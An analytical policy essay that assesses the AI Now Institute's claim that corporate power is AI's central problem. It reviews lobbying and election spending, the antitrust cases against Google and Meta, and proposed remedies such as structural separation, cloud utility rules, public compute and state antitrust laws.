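A few companies could dominate AI without that being its most serious problem. Two companies make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, for example, but people who worry about flying mostly worry about crashes. The critics therefore need a further argument to show that corporate power matters more than biased software, lost jobs or unsafe models.

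The AI Now Institute's April 2023 landscape report, *Confronting Tech Power*, called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry "the core problem that AI presents". That October, managing director Sarah Myers West told competition officials that there was "no issue more important" in AI policy (*AI Now Managing Director Sarah Myers West Gives Remarks*, 2023).

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) updated the argument two years later in *Artificial Power*. They thank staff of Open Markets, the American Economic Liberties Project and the Economic Security Project for contributions and feedback, so the report is a reasonable guide to the movement's thinking, though those staff did not necessarily agree with it.

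### How one cause could explain many harms

AI Now argues that companies that control compute, data and access to users become so rich and so important to the economy that they can influence governments, and that they use this influence to stop or weaken rules. They and the businesses that copy them can then go on watching workers, collecting personal data, selling faulty products and building polluting data centres. If this is right, campaigners on labour, privacy, safety and the environment all face the same opponents, and limiting these companies' power would help all of them.

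In this account, the large technology companies' political influence comes from more than donations. The AI Now Institute argued that American officials had come to treat these companies as assets in a contest with China, which made restraining them look unpatriotic. Many governments had also come to depend on the companies' services during the pandemic.

The companies can also support a weak rule to prevent a stronger one. Microsoft backed a Washington state facial recognition law that required audits, when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. AI Now distrusts audits partly for this reason. It thinks they take up regulators' and campaigners' time without reducing the companies' power.

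### Power instead of progress

In the last chapter of its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute advised campaigners to treat AI as "a fight about power, not progress". Campaigners would then argue about who decides where AI is used and who gains from it. If they argued about progress, companies would promise cures for cancer, critics would point to errors, and every new model would reopen the dispute. In the introduction, the institute made the same argument about ChatGPT, writing that whether the chatbot is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

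AI Now's advice is partly about tactics. It thought the best-known warnings about AI, on technical bias and human extinction, were remote from most people's lives. It recommended three other subjects: the Department of Government Efficiency (Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in the Trump administration), data centres, and software that uses personal data to set prices and wages. Each would give AI campaigners allies, such as public-sector unions or environmental groups.

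The choice of data centres was shrewd, since American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). It is less clear that voters accept the theory behind the campaign. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, mainly for environmental and quality-of-life reasons. People with those reasons would presumably object just as much to a small company's data centre.

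The advice also doesn't specify how much benefit is worth giving up. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it will lead to more deaths, no matter who owns it. AI Now answers that the companies overstate the benefits, but this is also a claim about progress.

### Whether market power buys political power

There is a simple economic reason to expect concentrated industries to lobby well. Suppose that defeating a bill is worth *V* to an industry of *n* equal firms, and that a campaign against it costs *C*. A firm will pay for the campaign alone only if

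*V* ÷ *n* > *C*

If a bill would cost an industry of five equal firms $1 billion, each firm would save $200 million by defeating it and would gladly pay for a $50 million campaign alone. In an industry of a hundred such firms, each would save only $10 million and would wait for the others to pay. Trade associations partly solve this problem, and farmers and estate agents lobby very effectively through theirs despite being numerous. So concentration makes political influence easier to get, but an industry can have influence without being concentrated.

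AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-aligned groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter election finance rules. Some of these groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Others don't disclose their donors.

The total overstates the industry's united strength because it covers two networks with different goals. Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that it not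 spend the money on elections.

The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation.

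In the general election, industry money may have begun to hurt the candidates it supported. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, though some probably would have lost anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

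Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Spending on safe seats is a poor way to change who sits in Congress, but it could still buy the goodwill of members who would have won anyway. The election results alone therefore can't show that the money was wasted.

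The industry has been more successful at the White House. In September 2026, technology executives had lunch with President Trump and left with a voluntary agreement on AI safety, which Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had largely devised. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reports Public Citizen's estimate that the executives, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaigns, settlements and favourite projects. He treats this as economic power turning into political power. But Elon Musk, who made his fortune mainly in cars and rockets, accounts for $105 million of the total, so his influence is much better evidence of what very rich people can do than of concentration in AI.

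Lobbying figures have a similar weakness. More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence*, but many of them may work for the industry's customers or critics. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that technology companies made up only 16% of the clients that lobbied on AI in 2023.

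AI Now also claims that corporate political power blocks regulation. Its best example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety documentation and reviews for the most advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it, eight Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to reject it, and he vetoed it in 2024. But he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, a year later, and New York now has its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

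AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* finds 249 cases of suspected industry capture in 100 articles published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. One of the most common was the argument that "regulation stifles innovation". The count shows how often companies try to shape the debate, but not how often they changed a law. Policymakers clearly listen to the industry, and it has delayed and weakened some rules. There is much less evidence that it can block rules in general, and public hostility is making that harder.

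### Which harms would remain among small firms

AI Now's claim that many harms share a common cause implies that those harms would shrink if the industry were less concentrated. One way to test this is to imagine hundreds of small firms supplying AI under current laws.

| Harm | If many small firms supplied AI |
|---|---|
| One cloud failure disrupts many hospitals | Much rarer, because hospitals would use different suppliers |
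| A supplier overcharges or cuts off dependent businesses | Mostly gone, because they could switch |
| Companies use personal data to set prices and wages | Smaller where customers and workers can easily go elsewhere |
| Faulty software rejects job applicants | Much the same, because employers choose it and applicants can't refuse it |
| Data centres use electricity and water | Much the same, because total demand decides how much |
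| Criminals use AI for fraud or hacking | The same or worse, because regulators would have more suppliers to watch |

The kind of harm in the first row has already happened. In 2017 a typing error at Amazon's cloud business took down systems at several hospitals. Concentration causes that kind of harm and the mistreatment of dependent businesses, but it explains much less about the other harms in the table.

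In 2025 the AI Now Institute wrote that automated systems concentrate power among those who deploy them, meaning employers, landlords, banks and government agencies. That seems right, but the power in AI Now's examples often doesn't come from the market dominance of technology companies. An employer's power over a job applicant, for instance, doesn't depend on Google's market share and would survive Google's break-up. Using the word "power" for both relationships makes the problems seem to share a cause more often than they do.

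AI Now's partial answer is that the largest companies set the pattern for everyone else. Google and Facebook made advertising based on people's behaviour so profitable that much of the web adopted it. But smaller firms copied it to make money, and they would still have that reason if the largest companies disappeared.

A better defence is that corporate power can obstruct solutions to other AI problems. Large AI companies may not cause biased hiring, but if they use their influence to stop a law against it, campaigners have to overcome that influence first. This argument could justify putting corporate power ahead of other problems, but its strength depends on the evidence that the companies can block such laws.

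Remedies for different harms also sometimes conflict, which would be surprising if the harms all had one cause. AI Now's example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to limit how other companies track people across the web. The plan was supposed to increase privacy, but it would have weakened Google's competitors while Google kept collecting data directly. AI Now concludes that privacy and competition officials should work together, which is sensible whether or not the larger theory is right.

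Some scholars doubt that concentration is a problem on balance. Goldstein and Salib (2026), who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, argue that a bit of market power in AI "might be a good thing", and observe that the industry is highly innovative with only a few companies. This is a fair reply to complaints about slow innovation, but not to the complaint about political influence. Myers West said that concentration encourages "a race to the bottom", but more competitors could make such a race worse.

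### Whether talk of AGI and extinction is a distraction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI benefits AI companies. As long as AGI seems about to arrive, investors keep paying for data centres, governments put off regulating, and other problems can be left for AGI to solve. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that people won't organise to stop climate change, so it is better to build data centres and hope that AGI finds the answer. Talk of AGI also raises the standing of engineers over people who know a field from working in it, such as nurses and teachers.

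The companies benefit from talk about AGI, but they would benefit just as much if their forecasts were true. Their interest is therefore a good reason to check what they say about AGI, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

The AI Now Institute also criticizes people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, arguing that their warnings make flawed products sound all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that existential risk has often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control of AI.

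Open Markets made a milder version of this argument in late 2023. Von Thun's *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023) presented monopoly as the neglected issue, a few weeks after Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic. Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) complained that the debates about generative AI and about monopoly had stayed largely separate, and that nobody could understand AI's "real and urgent harms" without looking at the power of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It argued that because regulators have limited resources, they should rank their goals and put threats to liberty and democratic institutions first. On this view, the time officials spend on extinction risk leaves them less time to deal with companies such as Amazon.

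The argument depends on attention being fixed, so that more for one danger means less for another. The autumn of 2023 fits this assumption poorly. Britain held a summit dominated by extreme risks, but Vice President Harris used it to demand action on present harms too. Two days before her speech, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that AI Now itself calls a bright spot, because it helped to hold government agencies accountable for their own use of AI. Interest in extreme risks may have drawn attention to AI in general. A proper test would compare how many hearings, bills and enforcement actions dealt with present harms before and after existential risk became prominent.

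SB 1047 is even harder for the critics to explain. The bill grew out of fears of catastrophe, and AI Now describes companies fighting it as hard as they could. If such fears mainly served the industry, it should have welcomed the bill. AI Now could reply that companies like the warnings but not binding laws. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and about fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. The British and American safety institutes also relied on voluntary cooperation from developers, which gave the companies a say in how governments tested them. The claim that companies prefer warnings to binding laws is narrower than the one about distraction and has better evidence.

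### AI Now's predictions after 18 months

The AI Now Institute's 2025 report also said that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon". This was wrong. According to the Campaign Legal Center, American AI revenue was about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures has already passed $100 billion in 2026. Revenue is not profit, but Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice what it spent on compute. It is still uncertain whether the industry as a whole will earn back its investment.

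AI Now also declared that AI "is a bubble" and asked when it would burst. The report cited Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation as a sign of excess, and the company listed its shares in November 2026 at about 24 times that. Anyone who took the report to mean that a crash was close has been wrong for a year and a half. Whether there is a bubble remains an open question, because prices in any bubble are high until it bursts, and Anthropic still has to pay for its long cloud contracts, mostly with money from customers who have made no long-term commitment.

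The third claim was that AI often doesn't work. That is wrong about the best models, which now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Businesses pay a lot for them.

AI Now was also writing about other systems, including the software that agencies and employers use to judge applications for benefits and jobs. Much of this software has little in common with a frontier model. Better chatbots are not evidence that these tools have improved, so the claim is still unresolved for them.

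The argument about power doesn't depend on these predictions. AI Now wrote that its case held "whether or not the technology even works well", and Hanley and von Thun, in *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, accept that recent advances are impressive. The predictions even weaken the argument a little, because if AI were useless and a crash were coming, many of these companies would soon lose their influence without campaigners' help. AI Now responds in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that the largest companies have hedged against that.

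The case for putting corporate power first is stronger if AI is highly capable. Employers now have to listen to their staff to some extent, because they can't run the business without them. If software could do most of the work, they would need their staff less and the software's owner more. AI Now Institute remarks in passing, in its chapter on AGI, that AGI would further concentrate power in the companies that control data and compute. Safety researchers have developed this point much further. Highly capable AI would also undermine organised labour, the remedy AI Now calls the clearest path, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.

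## The remedies proposed and what became of them

Most of the critics' remedies come from the regulation of older industries. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) take theirs largely from railway, telephone and electricity law, and work out how each remedy might apply to a layer of the AI supply chain. Sitaraman also directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Economic Security Project Action was to work with under Omidyar's 2023 funding plans. They thank Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project for suggestions.

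Their main complaint about antitrust law is that it works too late. An agency has to wait until a dominant firm has shut out its rivals, and then spend years proving it. They prefer rules that apply before any harm occurs. The usual objection is that AI changes too fast for anyone to write sensible rules. They reply that applications change quickly but the layers underneath are fairly stable, and that waiting gives the companies time to become too influential to regulate.

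The claim about stability has proved only partly right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still lead the cloud market, but a rule written for those three in 2024 would have missed SpaceX, which has since signed AI contracts as large as theirs. The cases against Google and Meta show that the claim about slowness has held up much better.

### The attempt to break up Google

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The court found Google liable in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. By then Judge Amit Mehta considered generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines. He explained the final terms that December in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), writing that the remedies were now as much about keeping Google from extending its dominance to generative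 AI as about search.

Many of the rules for Google's search engine therefore apply to Gemini as well. Google may pay Samsung to make Gemini the preset assistant on its phones, but only for a year at a time, and it can't forbid Samsung to install ChatGPT too. According to the Department of Justice, Google also can't refuse to license its other apps to a phone maker that leaves Gemini out. Approved competitors will receive part of Google's search index, data on what users click, and five-year licences to show Google's results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). In the first year they may use those results for at most 40% of their queries. The judgment lasts six years.

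The two sides then disagreed about which AI products the order covered. The government wanted to include every product that uses generative AI, while Google proposed a few narrow categories. Mehta chose products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of subjects. This covers chatbots but leaves out AI features that do other jobs in Gmail, Drive or Photos. As assistants move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, this definition could exclude much of what worries the critics.

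Competitors must show every year that they still plan to compete with Google, or they lose access to its data. Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to show this easily. His remedy for Google's monopoly may therefore help Microsoft and OpenAI, which are also giants, an odd result for a movement that objects to private power in itself.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser for several reasons. Courts treat a forced sale as a last resort, and the government had not shown that milder measures would fail. The government also needed to show a strong link between the illegal contracts and Google's monopoly, but there was plenty of evidence that a better product had helped Google stay dominant. The contracts had not closed Chrome to rivals. He also thought that separating the browser from Google's systems would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

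Open Markets filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases. Vaheesan (2026), who works there, argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the judges let Google keep the tools it had used to break the law. Google paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, and it may keep making such payments if they aren't exclusive. Judge Mehta feared that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them. Vaheesan answers that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage. He is surely right about Apple, but Mozilla gets most of its income from Google and might not survive a ban.

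According to the Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, AI disrupted Google's business while the court was still deciding what to do, which shows the limits of antitrust in fast-moving markets. Narechania and Sitaraman conclude from the same delays that regulators should step in earlier. The case doesn't settle which view is right, because OpenAI became a serious competitor without the judge's help but grew while Google was defending itself in court and had reason to avoid anticompetitive conduct.

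The advertising case ended similarly. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use its ad server to get access to its advertising exchange. In September 2026 she let Google keep both. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

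The search case is before the federal appeals court in Washington. Enforcers want the court to uphold the monopoly finding but also stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding thrown out, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

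Google and the government are also still arguing about what last year's order means. In October Google told the trial court that the government was demanding measures the judge had never intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Critics of conduct rules had predicted such disputes. A sale would have led to disputes too, but they probably would not have lasted six years.

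### Meta's win

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost on 18 November 2025. *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (Rosner and Jacobson, 2025) explains that Judge James Boasberg did not accept that "personal social networking" (roughly, keeping up with friends and family) was a separate market from social media in general. He also held that the FTC had to prove that Meta has monopoly power now, and that it had failed to do so.

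The FTC appealed in January 2026, with support from more than two dozen state attorneys general. It argues that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case went to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC's Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) calls the suit "regulator's remorse" because the FTC had let the Instagram purchase go ahead in 2012. Observers said the ruling would be hard to overturn (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit*).

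The date at which a court assesses monopoly power matters a great deal for AI. Suppose that an AI company buys its main rivals in 2027, the government sues in 2029 and the trial takes place in 2034. If only the market of 2034 counts, the company can escape liability because people no longer care about the product it dominates, even if its purchases did serious harm for years. But a judge who breaks up a company in 2034 ought to know whether it still has a monopoly. A court could use the date of the lawsuit to decide whether the company broke the law and the date of the trial to choose the remedy.

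### Separating cloud companies from AI models

Structural separation would avoid most of these arguments about conduct. Narechania and Sitaraman model it on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying goods made by companies they had a stake in. The ban was meant to remove a railway's reason to treat other shippers worse. Applied literally to AI, such a rule would stop Google from running Gemini on its own cloud, and Amazon from renting machines to Anthropic while it owned part of the company. A regulator would only have to check who owns what, which is much easier than checking whether a cloud company gives its own models faster service.

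The main economic objection to separation is that it can raise prices, because if one monopolist sells computing to another, each adds its own markup. In a hypothetical example, an AI service costs $2 a unit to provide, and the number of units people buy is 10 minus the price in dollars.

| Who supplies the service | Price | Units sold |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns the cloud and the model | $6 | 4 |
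| Two separate monopolists | $8 | 2 |
| A cloud monopolist supplying competing developers | $6 | 4 |
| Competing clouds and competing developers | $2 | 8 |

Separating the two monopolists raises the price by a third and halves sales. This objection is awkward for the critics because it is strongest if they are right that both cloud computing and models are concentrated. Separation does no such harm if the developers compete with each other, but it lowers the price only if the cloud companies compete too.

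There are two good replies. Large buyers and sellers can avoid the double markup by agreeing on a minimum payment and a low price per unit, and AI developers already sign contracts of roughly that kind. The table also assumes a fixed set of developers, but more might enter the market, and build better products, if they didn't have to rent machines from a competitor.

Separation would also cut developers off from some of their richest investors. That would have been a serious problem for Anthropic in 2024, but it would be less serious now that the company can sell shares to anybody.

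No cloud company has had to give up its AI models. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a 2021 bill that never became law, would have barred the largest online platforms from owning businesses that compete with their users. The Open Markets Institute still calls for break-ups, and its *Right of Way* (autumn 2026) proposed breaking up Google's mapping service and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent.

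### Cloud computing as a utility

A milder approach would let Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep their AI businesses but make them treat every customer alike. Open Markets has argued for regulating the cloud this way. In Narechania and Sitaraman's version, cloud companies would have to accept any customer, publish their prices and charge everyone the same. Regulators could also set the prices directly, as they do for electricity. Equal access without equal pricing would achieve little, since a cloud company could drive away an unwanted customer by charging it ten times as much.

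This would directly address a risk Anthropic disclosed to its investors, that its suppliers might serve their own AI products first when compute is short. But a rule against discounts can also weaken competition. For example, a cloud company might be selling 90 units at $10, each costing it $5, when a new developer offers to buy 20 more at $8. Selling to the developer alone at that price would earn the company another $60, but if it had to give everyone the same price, it would also lose $180 on its existing customers, so it would turn the offer down. Publishing prices also makes it easier for three large sellers to keep them aligned.

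Critics can fairly answer that the discounts go mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that small developers lack that bargaining power. A better rule might leave prices alone and ban only the most damaging practice, which is a cloud company serving its own models first in a shortage. A regulator would still have the hard job of monitoring how the company allocates its machines. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that equal-access rules are harder to enforce than separation, partly because customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. Congress has not adopted either approach for the cloud.

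### Interoperability and self-preferencing

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. Telephone companies, for example, have to let customers take their number to a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest similar rules for moving work between clouds. They also suggest a common API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, so that a business could switch from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting its software. Some of this has happened without a law, because many developers have copied OpenAI's format to make it easy for OpenAI's customers to switch to them.

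More ambitiously, Narechania and Sitaraman would consider requiring competitors to use federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model, but each keeps its own data and passes on only the adjustments to the model. No company would then be the only one to benefit from its users' data. But a company has less reason to collect good data, or to build a product that attracts it, if its rivals benefit equally. The advantage from chatbot users' data also seems fairly weak, so the rule would burden companies heavily for little benefit.

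Limits on self-preferencing stop a company from favoring its own products on a service that competitors also need. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have imposed them on the largest platforms. Supporters wanted to fill gaps in antitrust law, while opponents argued that the bill would discourage innovation and make it harder for platforms to protect users' security and privacy. Versions of the bill failed in two successive Congresses. In the search case, the plaintiffs asked Mehta for similar limits, including some on Google's AI products, and he refused.

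The European Union already has rules of this sort. Under its Data Act, cloud companies must help customers who want to leave, and from January 2027 may no longer charge them for switching. The Digital Markets Act is stricter, but applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The Commission relied on it for its July 2026 decision on rival assistants and Android. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses fell below the act's numerical thresholds, so in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate them anyway.

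As Narechania and Sitaraman recommend, Europe acted without first having to prove illegal monopolisation in court. It also has a motive that American legislators lack. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) linked Europe's recent measures to a wish to depend less on American companies and to the risk of coercion by the Trump administration. It is too early to judge the results, but if the rules work, Europeans should be switching cloud providers and AI assistants more often than Americans by about 2028.

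### Control of mergers and partnerships

Von Thun and Hanley want competition authorities to use their existing powers, which include reviewing partial acquisitions. An agency that objected to Google's investment in Anthropic could sue to make Google sell its shares, or settle for a ban on the most harmful terms, such as access to a rival's plans.

The Justice Department tried the first option in November 2024, when it proposed as part of its search remedies that Google give up its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the request and asked only for notice of future investments. Twenty months later Google bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock.

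Anthropic's objection was reasonable at the time, because a developer that loses a rich backer may fall further behind competitors whose backers are richer. It would be much less convincing today, when Google could sell its Anthropic shares gradually on the stock market.

The FTC's study of AI partnerships did not lead to a case against any of the three it examined, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to review Biden-era investigations that might burden AI. The European Commission also brought no case over Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, concluding in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained the lasting control that EU merger rules require. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which the Justice Department is reviewing, is the best current test of American merger policy on AI.

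### Public compute and CalCompute

Unlike the remedies discussed so far, which would change how private companies behave, a public option would add a government-owned supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman expect a public cloud to help researchers and others whose goals differ from those of private companies, and to make the market slightly more competitive.

Critics worry that a government might rent computing time from Amazon and call it public computing. The National AI Research Resource, a federal project to give researchers computing power and data, has had this problem from the start. AI Now and Data & Society criticised the plan on similar grounds in 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that donated resources to the pilot in 2024.

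As planned, California's CalCompute avoids the problem. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, creates a consortium to design a public cloud, to be housed within the University of California if possible. The consortium's 14 members are to include academics, labour representatives and technology experts. The law calls for a cloud platform that is "fully owned and hosted", with staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium must estimate CalCompute's cost, suggest how to fund it and propose rules on who may use it. Its report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027.

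CalCompute's weak point is its funding. SB 53 provided no money, and its CalCompute section takes effect only once a budget or another law funds it. Even if the consortium reports on time, it will deliver only a plan, and the legislature will have to find far more money for the computers than for the report.

New York's Empire AI, a computing centre shared by the state's universities, started in 2024 with plans to spend more than $400 million. Anthropic was spending about $62 million a day on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so $400 million would cover less than a week of its spending. The same amount would pay for about 180 research projects that each used 1,000 chips for a month, at around $2.2 million per project, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. A state can do a lot for academics and small start-ups, who have the most trouble getting chips, but it can't give a frontier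 developer an alternative to Google.

Lockwood raises a more basic objection in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, his notes on a Vanderbilt paper of the same name. He thinks that government can't build its own version of what the whole industry has built, and that more money won't solve its shortage of skilled people. He adds that public and private institutions have long worked together on the open-source software that AI depends on. This is a strong argument against a public cloud that tries to do without private suppliers, but a weaker one against CalCompute, which would presumably buy ordinary chips and run them at a university, as supercomputing centres have done for decades.

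### State antitrust laws

Two of the bills that Omidyar endorsed in California in 2025 changed the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. AB 325 covers pricing software that competitors share. If landlords all send their data to one program and follow its advice, rents can rise as though they had agreed on them. The law forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade or pressing others to adopt its prices. It also makes these cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the competitors acted independently.

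SB 763 raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million and allowed prosecutors to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Both laws took effect in January 2026.

AB 325 gives businesses reason to be nervous about using ordinary pricing tools, many of which draw on competitors' public prices. To win, a plaintiff must still prove an agreement or coercion, but a company may settle a weak case rather than pay for years of litigation.

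Neither law does much about the concentration the critics describe. The Cartwright Act mainly covers agreements between firms, so a cloud company that favours its own models on its own initiative falls outside it. The larger fines would also mean little to Google. Both laws are useful against price-fixing by software, a real harm that smaller companies can also cause.

### Government shares in AI companies

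In 2026 politicians from both parties became interested in government stakes in AI companies, a remedy that most of the movement had not asked for. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government own 50% of the leading AI companies, and OpenAI offered it 5%, according to the R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026). On 10 June, President Trump announced that the administration was exploring stakes in major AI companies. It was already buying shares elsewhere, and by November the government owned stakes in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026).

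The Open Markets Institute opposed the idea in its newsletter of 17 November, calling it "fundamentally unworkable". One argument for that view is that ownership would make the government the companies' ally. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) observes that a fund that owned part of Nvidia would want it to sell as many chips as possible. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has large holdings in oil companies and does not seem to have made them greener. A 50% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at its listing value of about $1.5 trillion, and a new rule that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the government about $75 billion.

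That can't be the whole case, because the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and still regulates companies. But a tax applies to whichever company succeeds. If a start-up overtakes Anthropic, the Treasury taxes the start-up instead, whereas a government that owned half of Anthropic would lose a great deal of money. That government would therefore have a reason to protect the current leaders from newcomers, which is the opposite of what an anti-monopoly group wants.

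Supporters, including those writing in The Nation (2026), see public ownership as a way to give citizens a share of the wealth. Shares with votes would also give the public some control. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) separates these two aims. Shares without votes would bring in money but leave management alone. A golden share, which lets a government veto certain decisions, would give the public some control but no money. Neither would make the companies smaller or give their customers more choice.

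Opposition also comes from people who agree with Open Markets about little else. *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, published on ICLE's Truth on the Market, warns that Washington would become part owner of companies that shape what Americans read and believe. Critics of private power have their own reason to share this fear, because a president who controlled both the regulators and the shares would have more power over AI than any company does now.

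### How much the advocacy changed

The funded groups supported many of these measures. For most, there is very little evidence that the outcome would have been different without the groups.

The funded groups deserve the least credit for the court cases. The first Trump administration brought the Google search case less than a year after the Anti-Monopoly Fund made its first grants, and 49 states eventually joined it or a related suit. The FTC first sued Meta in the same few months. Open Markets wanted Google to sell parts of its advertising business, but the judge refused to order it. Open Markets' briefs may have improved the government's arguments, but the outcomes provide no evidence that they did.

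The groups mostly lost in Congress. The most important of the competition bills that the Tech Oversight Project campaigned for in 2022 never got a vote in the full House or Senate. The movement did no better with the White House. In its submission on the administration's AI plan, the Open Markets Institute praised cooperation between American, British and European competition authorities. In July 2025 dozens of groups, including AI Now, endorsed a People's AI Action Plan, a short demand that AI policy serve the public before the largest technology companies. The administration's plan, published the same week, called for less regulation.

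The movement may have had more influence through people than through campaigns. Lina Khan worked at Open Markets before she chaired the FTC, and under her the agency wrote stricter merger guidelines and began its study of AI partnerships. The group gave her experience and a platform, so its donors can claim some indirect credit. But Khan was also a well-known scholar, and President Biden chose her for the job.

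California provides the best evidence of direct influence. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53, which in that state means it helped bring the bill to a legislator and shape it. This is much stronger evidence than an endorsement, which takes little work. The group's influence is probably clearest on the bill's CalCompute provision, which few other interests had reason to push for. Much of the rest of the bill had support from AI safety groups, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

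The state antitrust laws are harder to credit to anyone. Legislators across the country already knew about pricing algorithms because the Justice Department had sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, in August 2024. A good test of whether the funding mattered would be to compare California with states that considered similar bills but had no funded campaign. Drafts and amendments would also be useful evidence if they showed that a grantee's wording had entered the law.

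## What safety researchers mean by power concentration

Most of those remedies are meant to stop a few companies from dominating a market. Some AI safety researchers use "power concentration" for a different danger, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, describes a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else". *PowerBench* (2026) includes a definition by Stead and Hobbs (2026) that splits extreme concentration into three parts: some people acquire power, others lose it, and the new arrangement becomes entrenched.

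### How a few people could seize a country

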